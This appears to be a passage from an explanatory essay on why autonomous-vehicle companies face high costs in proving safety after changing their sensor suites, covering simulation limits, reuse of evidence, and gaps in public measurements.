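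Proving that cars are safe gets more expensive as they get safer. The 30 million crash-free miles in the earlier Waymo example would be 3 million if the target were ten times less strict. Kembhavi (2025) makes the same point about real-world testing in *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels*, the summary of a talk about Wayve's work. Testing takes more miles as visible errors become rarer. Retraining doesn't necessarily get more expensive as cars get safer. It may be the larger part of the switching cost for a company with a mediocre system, but proving safety is probably the larger part for one as safe as Waymo.

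Simulation can catch bad software before it reaches the road. Wayve's newer GAIA-3 can test the same scene with different sets of cameras, and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that its simulated tests closely match real driving. But a company can confirm that match for a new sensor suite only by driving with it. If the simulator makes fog slightly too thin, for example, every simulated mile in fog will repeat the error.

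It would be cheaper to reuse part of the old evidence. A company could put both sensor suites on the same cars and check that the new one detects everything the old one does, from at least as far away. If the decision-making software hasn't changed, much of its record should still count. This argument would be reasonable for a small change, such as a sharper camera, but much weaker for removing lidar, for the reason given in Waymo's case.

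Driver assistance needs less proof of safety than a robotaxi because a human supervises it. A carmaker can change the sensors of an assistance product after retraining the software and doing ordinary testing, while a robotaxi company has to show that the new system is safe without supervision. A robotaxi company can therefore be locked into its sensors when a carmaker selling driver assistance would not be.

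### What nobody has measured in public

The published experiments score object detectors, which doesn't show how safely a complete system would drive. No public experiment seems to have moved a complete driving system from one sensor suite to another and compared crashes, or how often a human had to take over, before and after. A loss of 10 points of mAP could make a car much more dangerous, or make almost no difference if the missed objects are parked cars on the other side of the road.

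The camera experiments are also simulations, which isolate the effect of moving a camera but leave out dirt, glare and differences between manufacturers' lenses. All the experiments use far less data than a carmaker has. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a system trained on billions of miles loses 2 per cent or 20 per cent of its accuracy when its cameras move.

The Japanese experiment shows that a company can reuse most of its lidar data with a new set of lidars. There is no comparable figure for how many lidar recordings a company would need to add lidar to a mature camera system if it already had billions of miles of camera data. This is the most important gap, because Tesla's switching cost depends heavily on that number. Rivian will soon have R2s with and without lidar on the same roads. Comparing them would be close to the experiment needed, although the lidar cars will also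 have a faster computer.
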